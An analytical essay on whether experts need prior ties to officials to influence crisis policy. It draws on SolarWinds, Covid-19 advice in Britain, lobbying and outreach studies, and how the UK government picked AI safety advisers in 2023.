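In December 2020, the public learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' widely used network software and had entered several American government agencies. Nine months earlier, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission had published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, to report serious cyberattacks to the federal government. Sherm reports that this law drew heavily on the commission's recommendations,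 and that the government had implemented roughly 80% of them within five years.

Congress created the commission by law, and two sitting members of Congress chaired it. They could introduce its recommendations as bills and vote for them. Sherm's caveat about relationships inside government applies fully here. A campaign group could learn from the commission to write specific proposals early, but it could not copy the commission's ties to Congress.

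The timing also weakens the case as evidence about crises. Congress passed the reporting law about fifteen months after the SolarWinds hack became public, which is long enough for a newcomer to meet committee staff and circulate a proposal. In between, a ransomware attack had shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supply for the eastern United States. Other recommendations did not depend on the hack. Both chambers had approved a defence bill that created a National Cyber Director, one of the commission's main proposals, a few days before the hack became public. The high rate of implementation may reflect the commission's strength in ordinary politics more than anything that happened in the emergency.

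### Covid-19 in Britain

Britain already had a procedure for getting scientific advice when the pandemic began. In an emergency, the government's chief scientific adviser convenes the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), whose participants change with the problem. Patrick Vallance, who held the post in January 2020, led the group with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. They could draw on people who already advised the government. One standing committee of academics modelled pandemic influenza, and another watched for new respiratory viruses. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London and John Edmunds of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, whose models became prominent in the debate over lockdown, were both among these advisers.

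Of the three cases, this one seems to fit the milder form of the necessity claim best. Officials needed advice within days, and they got much of it through existing committees. But Ferguson and Edmunds were also among the country's leading experts on how epidemics spread. A chief scientific adviser with no earlier contacts, looking only for the best-qualified modellers, would probably have called them too.

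Choosing advisers from established circles has a drawback, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry described in its first report, in July 2024. It found that ministers had received too narrow a range of scientific opinion and had not sufficiently challenged the advice they got, which groupthink had often undermined. These findings are about preparations before the pandemic, not SAGE's meetings in 2020, but they concern the kind of standing expert network from which SAGE drew. Like the Treasury in 2008, the British government had prepared for a somewhat different crisis. Its pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was written for influenza, so it was a poor guide to another virus.

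People outside SAGE complained that its early meetings relied heavily on modelling and drew on too little practical experience of local public health. One of the best-known outsiders was David King, who had been chief scientific adviser under Tony Blair. In May 2020 he set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, which held its meetings in public. Few scientists knew Whitehall better than King, yet he ended up addressing the government largely through the media.

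### Channels between experts and officials

Wilkinson and colleagues argue for preparing institutions and expert back-channels, drawing on the financial crisis, Covid-19 and the WannaCry attack, which locked computers in Britain's National Health Service. They think informal contacts between companies and public bodies may have sped up the response to WannaCry. Such contacts can also work across borders when formal diplomacy is too slow.

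WannaCry also provides the clearest example of a stranger making a difference. An independent security researcher stopped the attack from spreading by registering a domain name. He didn't need officials to trust him, because he could act alone and everyone could see that it had worked. The necessity claim is about getting officials to listen, so this case doesn't refute it, but it does suggest that the claim matters less for people who can fix a problem themselves or whose advice officials can test at once.

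How much influence experts have depends on the kind of crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that officials defer more readily to technical experts in fields where those experts have settled authority, such as finance and cybersecurity. During Covid-19, disputes over the virus's origins and over the experts themselves made cooperation harder. Even an excellent relationship with a ministry might therefore be of little use to an adviser once the ministry's critics have made the adviser a political target.

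The three case studies can suggest these conclusions but can't test them. Wilkinson and colleagues chose the cases to show different kinds of response, then looked for features that separated the better outcomes from the worse. With so few cases, many other features would separate them too.

### The prepared people nobody remembers

Another weakness of case histories is that people usually write them about winners. Suppose 100 groups have proposals ready when a crisis comes, 80 with close ties to officials and 20 without, and the eventual law draws on five of them. Even if ties make no difference, four of those five will have them on average, because most of the groups do. A historian who interviews the five will hear from four about the relationships they built, and may conclude that relationships decided the matter. To find out, she would have to compare the success rates, which are 5%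 for both the connected groups (four of 80) and the others (one of 20).

The example's numbers are invented, but the problem is real in Washington, where nearly everyone who works on a subject for long gets to know officials. One would expect successful proposals to come from well-connected people whether or not the connections helped. Sherm's examples are also selected in another way, since all of them ended in major legislation. They leave out crises after which Congress did nothing, and anything written by people who had prepared for those crises.

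Unused preparation is also hard to see. The Los Angeles Times' *Suddenly, those bailout buckets looked too small*, written as the rescue took shape and while the April memo was still secret, dated the discussion of a broad bailout to the Monday of that week. Had the markets recovered that summer, the memo would probably have gone unused, and nobody would now cite it as evidence for or against planning ahead.

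Swagel's account is unusually useful because he describes proposals that the Treasury turned down. Feldstein and the FDIC were well prepared and well connected, but both failed to persuade the Treasury. These two failures don't show that connections are useless, since people without them may have failed even more often, and Swagel would have had less reason to remember those failures. A better study would list every serious proposal made before a crisis, record its authors' ties to officials, and track which proposals officials used. The Solarium Commission's published recommendations make part of this possible, but a success rate of 80% means little without the rate for comparable proposals from people without seats in Congress.

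## Do relationships matter apart from expertise?

When Alan Greenspan warned the Treasury in January 2008 that a once-in-a-century event might be under way, officials had good reason to take him seriously, both because they knew him and because he had run the Federal Reserve for more than 18 years. A case history can't show which reason mattered more. To separate the two, researchers need cases where an adviser's ties change while her knowledge stays the same, or the reverse. Economists have found such cases among professional lobbyists, and a few research teams have tried to create them by randomly choosing which officials an expert contacts.

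### What people say helps

Most research on the question has relied on asking people. Oliver, Innvar and colleagues (2014), in *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence*, gathered 145 studies from more than 59 countries, most of them about health policy. They counted how many studies reported that each factor helped get evidence used. Access to research was reported most often, in 65 studies, followed by collaboration between researchers and policymakers in 49 and clear, relevant and reliable findings in 46. Good relationships with policymakers appeared in 39, and good relationships with researchers or information staff in 37.

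The counts show how often a factor came up, not how much it mattered. They also rest mainly on opinion. According to Oliver and colleagues, 109 of the 145 studies reported what respondents perceived, while only 11 reported observations of evidence in use and 14 relied on documentary proof. People with academic affiliations wrote 137 of the studies, and a researcher whose work has gone unread may prefer to blame a lack of contact. Officials' statements also call for some caution. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, one participant said it would be great "if academics contacted us more". That may well be sincere, but it is easy to say and doesn't show what happens when academics do make contact.

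Even if the respondents are right, contact could help for reasons that have little to do with trust. A researcher who talks to officials every month learns which questions they need answered and when, so her work becomes more relevant, and relevance is also high on the list. For a long time nobody had better evidence. In *Reducing the global burden of Preterm Birth through knowledge transfer and exchange*, Yamey, Horváth and colleagues (2016) looked for randomised trials of ways to bring research to health policymakers and found no relevant ones.

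### Lobbyists who lose a senator

Lobbying is easier to study because American law requires lobbying firms to report their clients, what each one pays and which lobbyists do the work. Between 1998 and 2008, lobbyists who had worked on a politician's or committee's staff in Congress each brought in about $350,000 a year, compared with about $170,000 for lobbyists with no background in federal government. Many people in Washington would attribute the gap to connections. Lobbyists often say that former staff are unusually able and learned how government works during their time in Congress.

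*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) tests whether clients pay lobbyists for their expertise or their relationships by tracking what happened to 1,113 former congressional staff who had become lobbyists when a politician they had worked for left Congress. When a senator retires, his former aide still knows as much about tax law and Senate procedure, but he can no longer vote. If clients were paying only for her general knowledge, her revenue should hold steady.

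In simplified form, their model is

log(revenue) = a + bP + controls

The term a is a separate constant for each lobbyist, which accounts for her talent and anything else about her that doesn't change over time. P is the number of her former employers still serving in Congress, and b is roughly the proportional change in revenue associated with having one more. The controls include her experience as a lobbyist and the changing fortunes of each party in each chamber. Party fortunes are included because politicians often leave when their party is losing power, which could hurt a lobbyist's business even if her connection to them made no difference.

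Revenue fell by an average of 24% for the 88 lobbyists who lost a senator. At the median, that is about $182,000 a year, counting the full value of every contract on which the lobbyist worked. The drop came in the first half-year after the senator left, with no clear decline beforehand, so it is unlikely that weak senators had hired weak staff whose business was already shrinking. Three years later, revenue was still about 20% down. Losing a member of the House of Representatives reduced revenue by about 10%, a result of borderline statistical significance.

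The loss also depended on the politician's power. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues looked separately at the committees that write tax law (Finance in the Senate, Ways and Means in the House) and those that allocate spending (Appropriations in both chambers).

| Committee of the departing politician | Fall in the lobbyist's revenue |
|---|---|
| Senate Finance | 36% |
| Senate Appropriations | 31% |
| Neither of these Senate committees | None detectable |
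| House Ways and Means | 35% |
| House Appropriations | None detectable |
| Neither of these House committees | None detectable |

This is good evidence that a tie to a particular powerful person is valuable in itself. The other 76% of revenue can't all be credited to expertise, because the lobbyists still knew other politicians and plenty of staff, and the data covered only their ties to former employers. The 24% reflects more than trust, because a former aide also knows which arguments her old boss finds persuasive and what his voters care about, and that knowledge loses most of its value when he leaves office. The model separates her tie to him from her general expertise, but it can't show whether clients were paying for his trust in her or her understanding of him.

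### Following the politician or the subject

If connections matter more than knowledge, lobbyists should stay with the politicians they know when those politicians take up new subjects. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, tested this with records on about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They treated a lobbyist's donation to a politician's campaign as a sign that the two knew each other. The median donation was $500, which seems too little to buy much. The measure is rough, since it identified only about 40% of the pairs in which the lobbyist had once worked for the politician.

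Lobbyists followed their politicians into new subjects. When a member of Congress moved from a health committee to a defence committee, for example, lobbyists who had donated to that member became more likely to take up defence work. The overlap in new subjects between a lobbyist and a politician was 17% to 77% higher for connected pairs than the average for all pairs, depending on the statistical controls. Lobbyists who specialised in one subject were less likely to follow a politician, and those from the opposite party did not follow at all.

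Lobbyists' party ties gave some evidence that expertise matters. Bertrand and colleagues classed lobbyists as specialists if at least a quarter of their work each year, by value, was on the same issue. About 26% of the specialists connected to a politician belonged to the opposite party, compared with about 17% of the non-specialists. One explanation, from the theory of advice, is that an official can learn more from two biased advisers if they lean in opposite directions, because each can expose the other's exaggerations. A politician who wanted only favours would have no obvious reason to turn to the other party for specialists in particular.

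Expertise can get an adviser a hearing from politicians who don't share her politics, although few advisers manage it. Specialists from the opposite party made up only 7.6% of the lobbyists connected to a typical politician, while non-specialists from the politician's own party made up 59.1%. The opposite-party specialists also had ties to the politician, since they had donated to the politician's campaign. The finding suggests that expertise helps people form ties across party lines, but it doesn't show that expertise makes ties unnecessary.

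Clients paid more for connections than for expertise. Among contracts on the same issues with the same number of lobbyists, those that included someone with a relevant connection cost 8% to 10% more, while those that included a relevant specialist cost 3% to 5% more. When Bertrand and colleagues estimated how much each lobbyist added to a contract's price, specialists earned no premium.

They found that when spending on an issue rose suddenly, more lobbyists began to work on it, but most of the new arrivals were not specialists, and the specialists' revenue didn't rise. A crisis would probably also draw in people who already know the right politicians but have never worked on the subject. An expert who has spent years on the subject without meeting any politicians might then have to compete with these newcomers for attention.

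### What a fee can't measure

Lobbying revenue is an imperfect measure of influence because it reflects what clients will pay, and clients are partly guessing. A company that hires a senator's former aide can see that it got a meeting, but not how the senator would have voted without one. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that clients get anything for their money. They argue that firms would hardly pay so much unless they expected a return. That is reasonable, but such expectations can be wrong, as when people pay a lot for investment advice that doesn't beat the market.

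Prices also depend on scarcity. A drug company employs hundreds of people who understand its products, so it has little need to buy expertise from a lobbyist, but it may not employ anyone whose calls the committee chair returns. The company will then pay more for the connection, even if its own scientists supply the information that changes the chair's mind. Bertrand and colleagues interpret their results in much the same way, and think connected lobbyists may bring credibility that helps information get through. They quote John Boehner, then a Republican congressman, who said in 2006 that without long-standing personal relationships members had "no way" to tell honest lobbyists from dishonest ones. Sobel's model of the adviser with hidden motives describes the same problem.

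Finally, many advisers in a crisis don't charge. A measure based on fees would show no influence for an unpaid epidemiologist who talks a minister out of a bad decision. The lobbying studies show that, in ordinary years, private clients value ties to powerful politicians enough to pay for them. Studying officials directly is a better way to find out whether contact changes what they do.

### Introducing researchers to Congress

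In 2019, Crowley, Scott and colleagues began the first randomised trial of this kind in the American Congress, reported in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021). They worked with 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers on child and family policy, and randomly assigned some offices to the Research-to-Policy Collaboration programme. Its staff first asked each office what it was working on and what evidence it needed. They then matched the office with a small team of researchers they had trained to explain their work without lobbying, and arranged meetings. Afterwards, the researchers wrote briefs, spoke at events or commented on draft bills. The other offices received publicly available research materials.

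The team then read the bills that the offices introduced over the next six months. Of the 405 bills on children and families, 108 contained language about research, such as a reference to a study or a call for one. The share of offices that introduced at least one such bill was about 23% higher in the programme than in the comparison group. This doesn't mean that the programme produced 23% more bills. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) stresses that these offices didn't legislate more, but were more likely to use evidence language in the bills they did introduce.

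Staff in the programme also rated research about 7% more highly as a way to understand issues, but no more highly as a way to directly shape a policy or defend a position they already held. Crowley and colleagues suggest that the programme encouraged open-ended discussion more than answers to specific questions. A more sceptical reader could conclude that the programme changed how staff felt about research more than how they used it.

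Officials who like research may seek out researchers, which weakens most of the other evidence, but random assignment rules out that explanation here. The two groups of offices also used research language to a similar degree in the six months before the trial. However, the programme gave offices a person to talk to, evidence chosen to fit their needs, and help with drafting, all at once. The comparison offices got none of these, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from the relationship. An anonymous service that answered staff's questions equally well might have had as large an effect.

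The programme's designers, who also ran the trial, warn that other groups may struggle to copy the programme "without prior work and relationship building". Its staff introduced researchers to offices but had to earn a hearing for the programme itself. This suggests that an organisation may be able to build ties once and use them to introduce many experts, who then don't each need their own.

### The same request over dinner

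An experiment in California came closer to changing the relationship while keeping the message the same. Political scientists worked with a lobbying firm to divide the state's legislators randomly into three groups, according to Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*. The firm asked to meet one group in their offices and another in a local restaurant, and left the third alone. In both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to back a particular state policy and say so on social media. Legislators invited to a restaurant were more likely to support the policy publicly, according to Grose and colleagues (2022), in *Social Lobbying*.

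The lobbyist knew just as much in the office as in the restaurant, so expertise can't explain the difference. One meal isn't much of a relationship, though, and a social media post commits a legislator to very little. A later paper, *Limits of Lobbying*, reports null effects from four field experiments, in which three lobbyists, including the president of a trade association, approached members of two state legislatures. It also concludes from the California experiment and one other that policy expertise on its own doesn't reliably change what legislators do.

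That conclusion may be too strong. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier experiment in which legislators who received a non-partisan technical briefing on a bill were 60% more likely to support it. The source of the information may explain part of the disagreement. Legislators have good reason to discount what even an expert lobbyist tells them about a bill, and less reason to discount a briefing from someone with no stake in it.

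### Emails from strangers during Covid-19

Scott and colleagues also ran the trial that bears most directly on the necessity claim, because it took place during a crisis and used unsolicited emails. They randomly assigned every US state and territorial legislator on a health committee either to receive emails (3,034 legislators) or to receive none (1,016). They kept the control group small because they thought it unethical to withhold useful information from more people than necessary in a pandemic.

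From March 2020 to March 2021, legislators in the first group and their aides received up to 75 short emails. Each was sent in a researcher's name and included a link to a one- or two-page fact sheet and an offer to answer questions. The subjects included masks, drug overdoses and domestic violence. The team then searched the legislators' social media accounts for posts that mentioned Covid-19 and contained any of about 200 research phrases, such as "evidence-based" or "data shows".

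Legislators who received the emails wrote 24% more of these posts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 48%, so the true effect could be very small or quite large. The increase was modest in absolute terms. About 70% of the legislators wrote no such posts, and the team estimates that the emails produced 789 extra posts over 16 months, or about one for every four legislators who received them. Posts with terms from data analysis rose the most, by 67%. Posts about producing new research fell, perhaps because legislators who kept receiving research saw less need for more.

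Few of the researchers can have known many of the legislators, who came from every state. If officials in a crisis ignored everyone they didn't already know, the emails should have had no effect. The trial is therefore evidence against a strong version of the necessity claim. It doesn't test the milder version, because it compared emails from strangers with no emails. The same fact sheets might have had a much larger effect if a trusted adviser had sent them, but the trial had no group that would have shown this.

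Existing relationships helped to make the researchers' emails relevant, because the team chose many of the topics from questions that legislative staff had raised with the Research-to-Policy Collaboration. Officials also tend to favor academics, so a campaign group that sent 75 emails of its own might do worse.

Each email to a list of some 3,000 legislators led on average to about two substantial exchanges, such as a request for a meeting or an invitation to testify. That response rate is tiny, but 75 mailings would produce around 150 exchanges. For a researcher without contacts, emailing legislators may be a better use of time than the response rate suggests.

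### Words and decisions

Both trials measured what officials wrote, and neither shows that an official chose a different policy because of what a researcher said. The email trial didn't check whether the posts were accurate, so a legislator who misused a statistic about masks would have counted as a success. In the trial in Congress, an office that added a call for a study to a bill could count as a success.

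Politicians often look for research after they have made up their minds, so a researcher who supplies a convenient study may be popular with an office without influencing it. Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024), in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence based policymaking*, found that congressional offices most often use science to support positions they already hold, and less often to form new policies. Staff in the trial in Congress didn't come to value research more for supporting existing positions, which is mildly reassuring, but the only evidence is their survey answers.

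Penn State Prevention Research Center's *Exploring legislative frameworks for leveraging and measuring research use* reports that bills with more research terms, especially technical ones, were more likely to get out of committee and become law. This is a correlation, and experienced sponsors with large staffs might both write more technical bills and be better at passing them. Because most bills in Congress fail, a trial would need far more than 96 offices to compare how many became law.

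### The same experts before two parties

An adviser's expertise can also count for more with one official than with another. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, *Science*, 2025) examined 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from 121 left- or right-leaning think tanks. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite scientific papers as those from Republican-controlled committees. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as those from right-leaning ones.

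The two sides also cited mostly different papers. Only 5% to 6% of the papers were cited by both sides, compared with the 12% to 13% Furnas and colleagues would have expected if party made no difference. This was true even when both sides wrote about the same policy. In one pair of reports on the minimum wage, the left-leaning think tank cited research on how the gains are distributed, and the right-leaning one cited research on lost jobs. The two reports cited 62 papers between them and had only one in common.

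A party may cite whatever suits its case, whether or not it trusts the source, so the team also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staff, civil servants and lobbyists. Among Democrats, 96% trusted scientists at least partially to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of Republicans. Complete trust was less common, at 44% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans. Some 61% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans considered the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, very trustworthy on public policy.

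Furnas and colleagues caution that Republicans may use other kinds of evidence missing from the data, although a preliminary check of hearing witnesses found no sign that Republicans relied more on people from outside research. They also note that American scientists lean Democratic and may study questions that interest Democrats, which would give Republicans less to cite.

The survey means that the same credential can help an adviser a lot in one office and little in the next. A scientist backed by the National Academies may need no introduction to most Democratic staff, but with many Republican staff she would probably have to rely more on her own record or on a colleague they already trust. However, the Republicans surveyed who work in and around government trusted scientists considerably more than ordinary Republican voters did.

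## Which AI experts did the British government consult in 2023, and why those?

In March 2023 the British government thought it too early to regulate the most capable AI systems. By November it had hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test those systems, with outsiders leading much of the work. British officials did much of the searching for experts themselves, because hardly anyone in their own department knew the subject, whereas in the trials with American legislators researchers approached officials. Many of the names of the people chosen in Britain are public, as are some of their earlier dealings with government, so we can check roughly how far earlier ties determined who was chosen.

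### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

The government published its AI white paper, a formal statement of its plans, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In September 2023, Laurie Clarke of Politico reported that the paper had dealt with existential risks in four words: "high impact, low probability". The actual wording was "high impact but low probability", and it appears in a sentence that makes a modest promise to act. The government planned a central unit to monitor AI risks that no single regulator covered, including existential risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. A researcher in a programme co-run by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge welcomed the sentence and looked forward to advising the government on the new unit.

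Otherwise the plan was to leave AI to existing regulators, each in its own field. Ministers wrote that acting specifically on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would be "premature". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces what happened next. The three wrote it for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that began at Oxford and advised the government in 2023, so they have a stake in how the story is told.

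In April the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the general-purpose systems that products like ChatGPT run on. At first the taskforce was mainly an industrial project. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the money would go into infrastructure and public procurement, to give Britain "sovereign" capabilities. Ministers also wanted the country to set a global standard for safety, but listed that after the economic aims.

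On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists the risks they discussed, from disinformation to "existential threats". According to Ritchie and colleagues, the executives also argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Two days later Sunak met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company. The government's position on regulation hadn't visibly changed by 31 May, when Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, still called it "keenly light touch". The day before, hundreds of scientists and executives had published a one-sentence warning that AI could cause human extinction.

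In June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. He also put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of the taskforce, whose emphasis moved from building AI to studying its dangers. In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, "frontier" meaning the most capable models. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) described a mid-October draft of the summit communiqué, which warned of "catastrophic" harm from such models, whether deliberate or accidental.

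The summit took place on 1 and 2 November. In the Bletchley Declaration, 29 signatories, including the United States, China and the European Union, agreed to work together on the risks of frontier AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the world's first government body of its kind. British law did not change. Shortly before the summit, Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". In February 2024 his government still preferred to rely on existing regulators, but it now accepted that binding rules for the most capable systems would probably come in time.

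### Whom the government brought in

Hogarth wrote in the taskforce's first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), that when he arrived in June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Rajkumar had three years' experience and had paused his doctorate to join in April. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had recruited him herself. Hogarth credits him with having "materially influenced" much of what the government did on AI safety. That is a generous colleague's judgement, but Rajkumar probably made some difference, since the department had no other specialist.

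By September Hogarth had an advisory board of seven:

- Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour
- Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI
- the deputy national security adviser, the director of GCHQ and the chief scientific adviser for national security
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges
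- Matt Clifford, an investor in start-ups, as vice-chair

Three of the seven were senior security officials whom the government already knew. The official biographies don't describe any of the seven as a specialist in discrimination, employment or privacy.

The taskforce also took on Yarin Gal of Oxford as research director and David Krueger, a Cambridge specialist in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), who helped plan research before the summit. Its partners included ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety, both non-profits concerned with catastrophic risk, but also Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and the Collective Intelligence Project, whose founders joined the taskforce to develop tests of AI's social effects. By the end of October, according to Hogarth (2023), the taskforce had 11 partners and had tripled the capacity of its research team.

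| Person or body | Role in 2023 | Earlier tie to government | Age of tie | What else could explain the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Taskforce chair from June | None in official announcements | – | Annual reports on AI since 2018; industry contacts; a widely read article in April |
| Matt Clifford | Helped set up the taskforce; joint summit representative | Chaired ARIA, a public research funding agency | Began before April 2023 | Experience of founding and funding start-ups |
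| Demis Hassabis | Met Sunak in May | Named adviser to the Office for Artificial Intelligence | Five years | Ran Google DeepMind, in London |
| Yoshua Bengio | Taskforce adviser; chair of an international scientific report | None in official announcements | – | Scientific standing |
| David Krueger | Helped plan taskforce research | None of his own; one of his doctoral students worked at DSIT | Months | Led a research group on alignment |
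| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Policy adviser at DSIT from April | None in official announcements | – | Technical skill that DSIT lacked |
| Jess Whittlestone and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Advice, a briefing in No. 10, a part-time secondment | Founders' civil service careers; reports and submissions | Two years of published work, plus earlier careers | AI policy research since 2018; a timely paper |
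| GovAI | Memos and secondments to DSIT | Its head of policy had advised the Cabinet Office | Began before 2023 | Research on AI governance since 2016 |

Official announcements list posts and qualifications, not friendships, so some people marked "none" in the table may have known officials privately. Even so, half the rows show no earlier work for government, including those for the taskforce's chair and its most eminent scientist, Bengio. Officials probably knew of Bengio by reputation, whether or not they had met him. His role grew after the summit, when the UK government commissioned him to chair a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI.

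Hassabis did have a tie to the government, which had named him an adviser to its new Office for Artificial Intelligence in 2018. But in May 2023 a prime minister would have wanted to meet the head of the country's most important AI company anyway, and Altman and Amodei were at the same meeting. Chief executives could also offer access to their companies' models, which no think tank could, and by mid-June the companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access.

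### The appointment of Ian Hogarth

Hogarth's case suggests that trust doesn't have to come from earlier contact with officials. In March he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems. In April he wrote in the Financial Times that the race to build "God-like AI" could make the human race obsolete or destroy it. About two months later, the government, which considered regulation premature, gave him a budget of £100 million and direct access to the prime minister.

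The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* attributes his appointment to his annual *State of AI* reports, a visiting professorship at University College London, and his commercial experience and "connections across the AI sector". It doesn't mention the article, and the idea that the article got him the job is a guess from the timing. The article may have brought him to Sunak's attention, or Sunak's advisers may have known of him for years.

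On the official account, Hogarth's credibility was about five years old, and he had earned it in public and in industry rather than in Whitehall. This fits what Australian politicians told Haynes and colleagues about finding experts through the media. It also suggests that either the necessity claim or the slowness claim can be true without the other, because an adviser may need years to become credible but not need to spend any of them with officials.

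His industry ties created a potential conflict of interest. Politico reported that he had invested in companies including Anthropic and Conjecture, an AI safety company. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

Hogarth in turn recruited openly, asking specialists anywhere in the world to get in touch through an online form. Among other places, the form circulated on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a post called *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest* by someone with no connection to the taskforce. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and many of its members work on AI risk. People Hogarth didn't know could apply, but those already in these circles were more likely to hear about the form and to have the skills he wanted.

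### How a think tank came to brief No. 10

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) fits the advice to prepare years ahead much better. Two former civil servants founded it, and it began work in 2020. Angus Mercer had been a policy adviser and speechwriter in the office of the international development secretary, according to CSER's *Angus Mercer*. Sophie Dannreuther had worked in seven departments, most recently the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, according to CSER's *Sophie Dannreuther*. They knew how officials made decisions before they had any particular AI policy to propose.

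They then built up a record of written policy work. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Our Work* lists a long report on extreme risks, *Future Proof*, in June 2021. That December, the centre announced Jess Whittlestone as head of AI policy, one of its first two hires beyond the founders. She had worked on AI policy since 2018, mostly at Cambridge. In August 2022 the centre sent evidence to a government review of computing power, and in September it published proposals on AI. In November, the month ChatGPT was released, it submitted evidence to a parliamentary inquiry into AI governance.

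When interest in AI surged, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) already had people, contacts and proposals. In July 2023 Whittlestone published a paper on regulating frontier models with colleagues at GovAI, academics, and staff of DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The paper explored licensing for the most powerful systems. CLTR presented it in No. 10 to the prime minister's special advisers on AI and senior DSIT officials, according to an internal CLTR update that Politico saw. By August Whittlestone was informally advising several policy teams at DSIT while arranging a temporary posting there. After the summit, CLTR confirmed that she had taken up the posting for one day a week.

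Whittlestone's route looks much like the one the CeSIA co-founder recommends, in which useful work on current problems leads to more sensitive requests. But the paper would probably have interested Sunak's advisers whoever had brought it. It dealt with exactly the models that worried them, few people had yet written in detail about how to regulate those models, and staff from three of the companies concerned had co-written it. CLTR's contacts probably made the briefing quicker to arrange. It is hard to say whether a group without such contacts would have got one a month later or not at all.

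It is also unclear how much the briefing changed. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) contributed to a government report, written for the summit, on nine voluntary safety practices for AI companies, so some of its advice reached an official text. In *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, its response to the white paper, CLTR had asked for technical standards that all developers of foundation models would have to meet, and for groundwork on regulating frontier models. It had also proposed that companies tell the government about their models' capabilities and use of computing power. The government didn't introduce the binding rules. Companies did publish their safety policies when the government asked, but that was an obvious request for a summit host to make. CLTR plainly had access in 2023, and its influence was greatest on matters where the government already wanted to act.

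### Patient contact or changed circumstances?

People concerned about existential risk had long been talking to the British government. In 2014 the annual report of the government's chief scientific adviser included a chapter by two Oxford philosophers, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014). Ord later worked on *Future Proof* with Whittlestone, Markus Anderljung of GovAI, Haydn Belfield of CSER and CLTR's founders.

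Members of this network differed on whether their own persistence deserved the credit. GovAI more or less said it did. In its *Annual Report 2023*, it called 2023 "the moment we had spent years preparing for" and described itself as exceptionally well placed to help. Belfield told Politico that existential-risk think tanks had petitioned government for years, on pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. He wasn't sure they had got any better at it, and said, "I just think the world's gotten worse."

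Neither GovAI nor Belfield is a disinterested source. GovAI was writing partly for donors, so it had an incentive to say their money was well timed. Belfield, who identifies as an effective altruist, was answering a reporter investigating whether the movement had too much influence, which gave him a reason to play down that influence.

The timing supports Belfield. Nine years of contact, starting in 2014, had changed AI policy little. The network may have helped get existential risk into a five-word phrase in the white paper and a short passage at the end of the 2021 national AI strategy, but ministers still thought regulation premature in March 2023. Within about ten weeks, Sunak had discussed existential threats with chief executives and called a summit. That long contact can't by itself explain such a quick change, but ChatGPT, the open letters and public alarm can. ITPro Today's *World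 Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit.

At an effective altruism conference in London that June, Clifford told the audience that most people in policy were unfamiliar with arguments about AI risk that nearly everyone in the room would know. This is another reason to doubt that patient contact had achieved much, since it suggests that years of briefings had not spread those arguments through Whitehall.

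Alarm about AI explains why the government wanted advice, but not why it chose these advisers. Two bodies with official ties at least as strong as CLTR's were less prominent in the new work. The AI Council, an official advisory body, had been advising ministers for three years. In the white paper, ministers thanked it and announced a review of its role, and none of the official biographies of the taskforce's first seven advisers mentions serving on it. The Alan Turing Institute, which a group of universities had set up with government funding in 2015, had written guidance with a regulator on how to explain AI decisions. Its chair welcomed the taskforce in April, but one of its ethics researchers, Mhairi Aitken, became a leading critic of the taskforce's direction.

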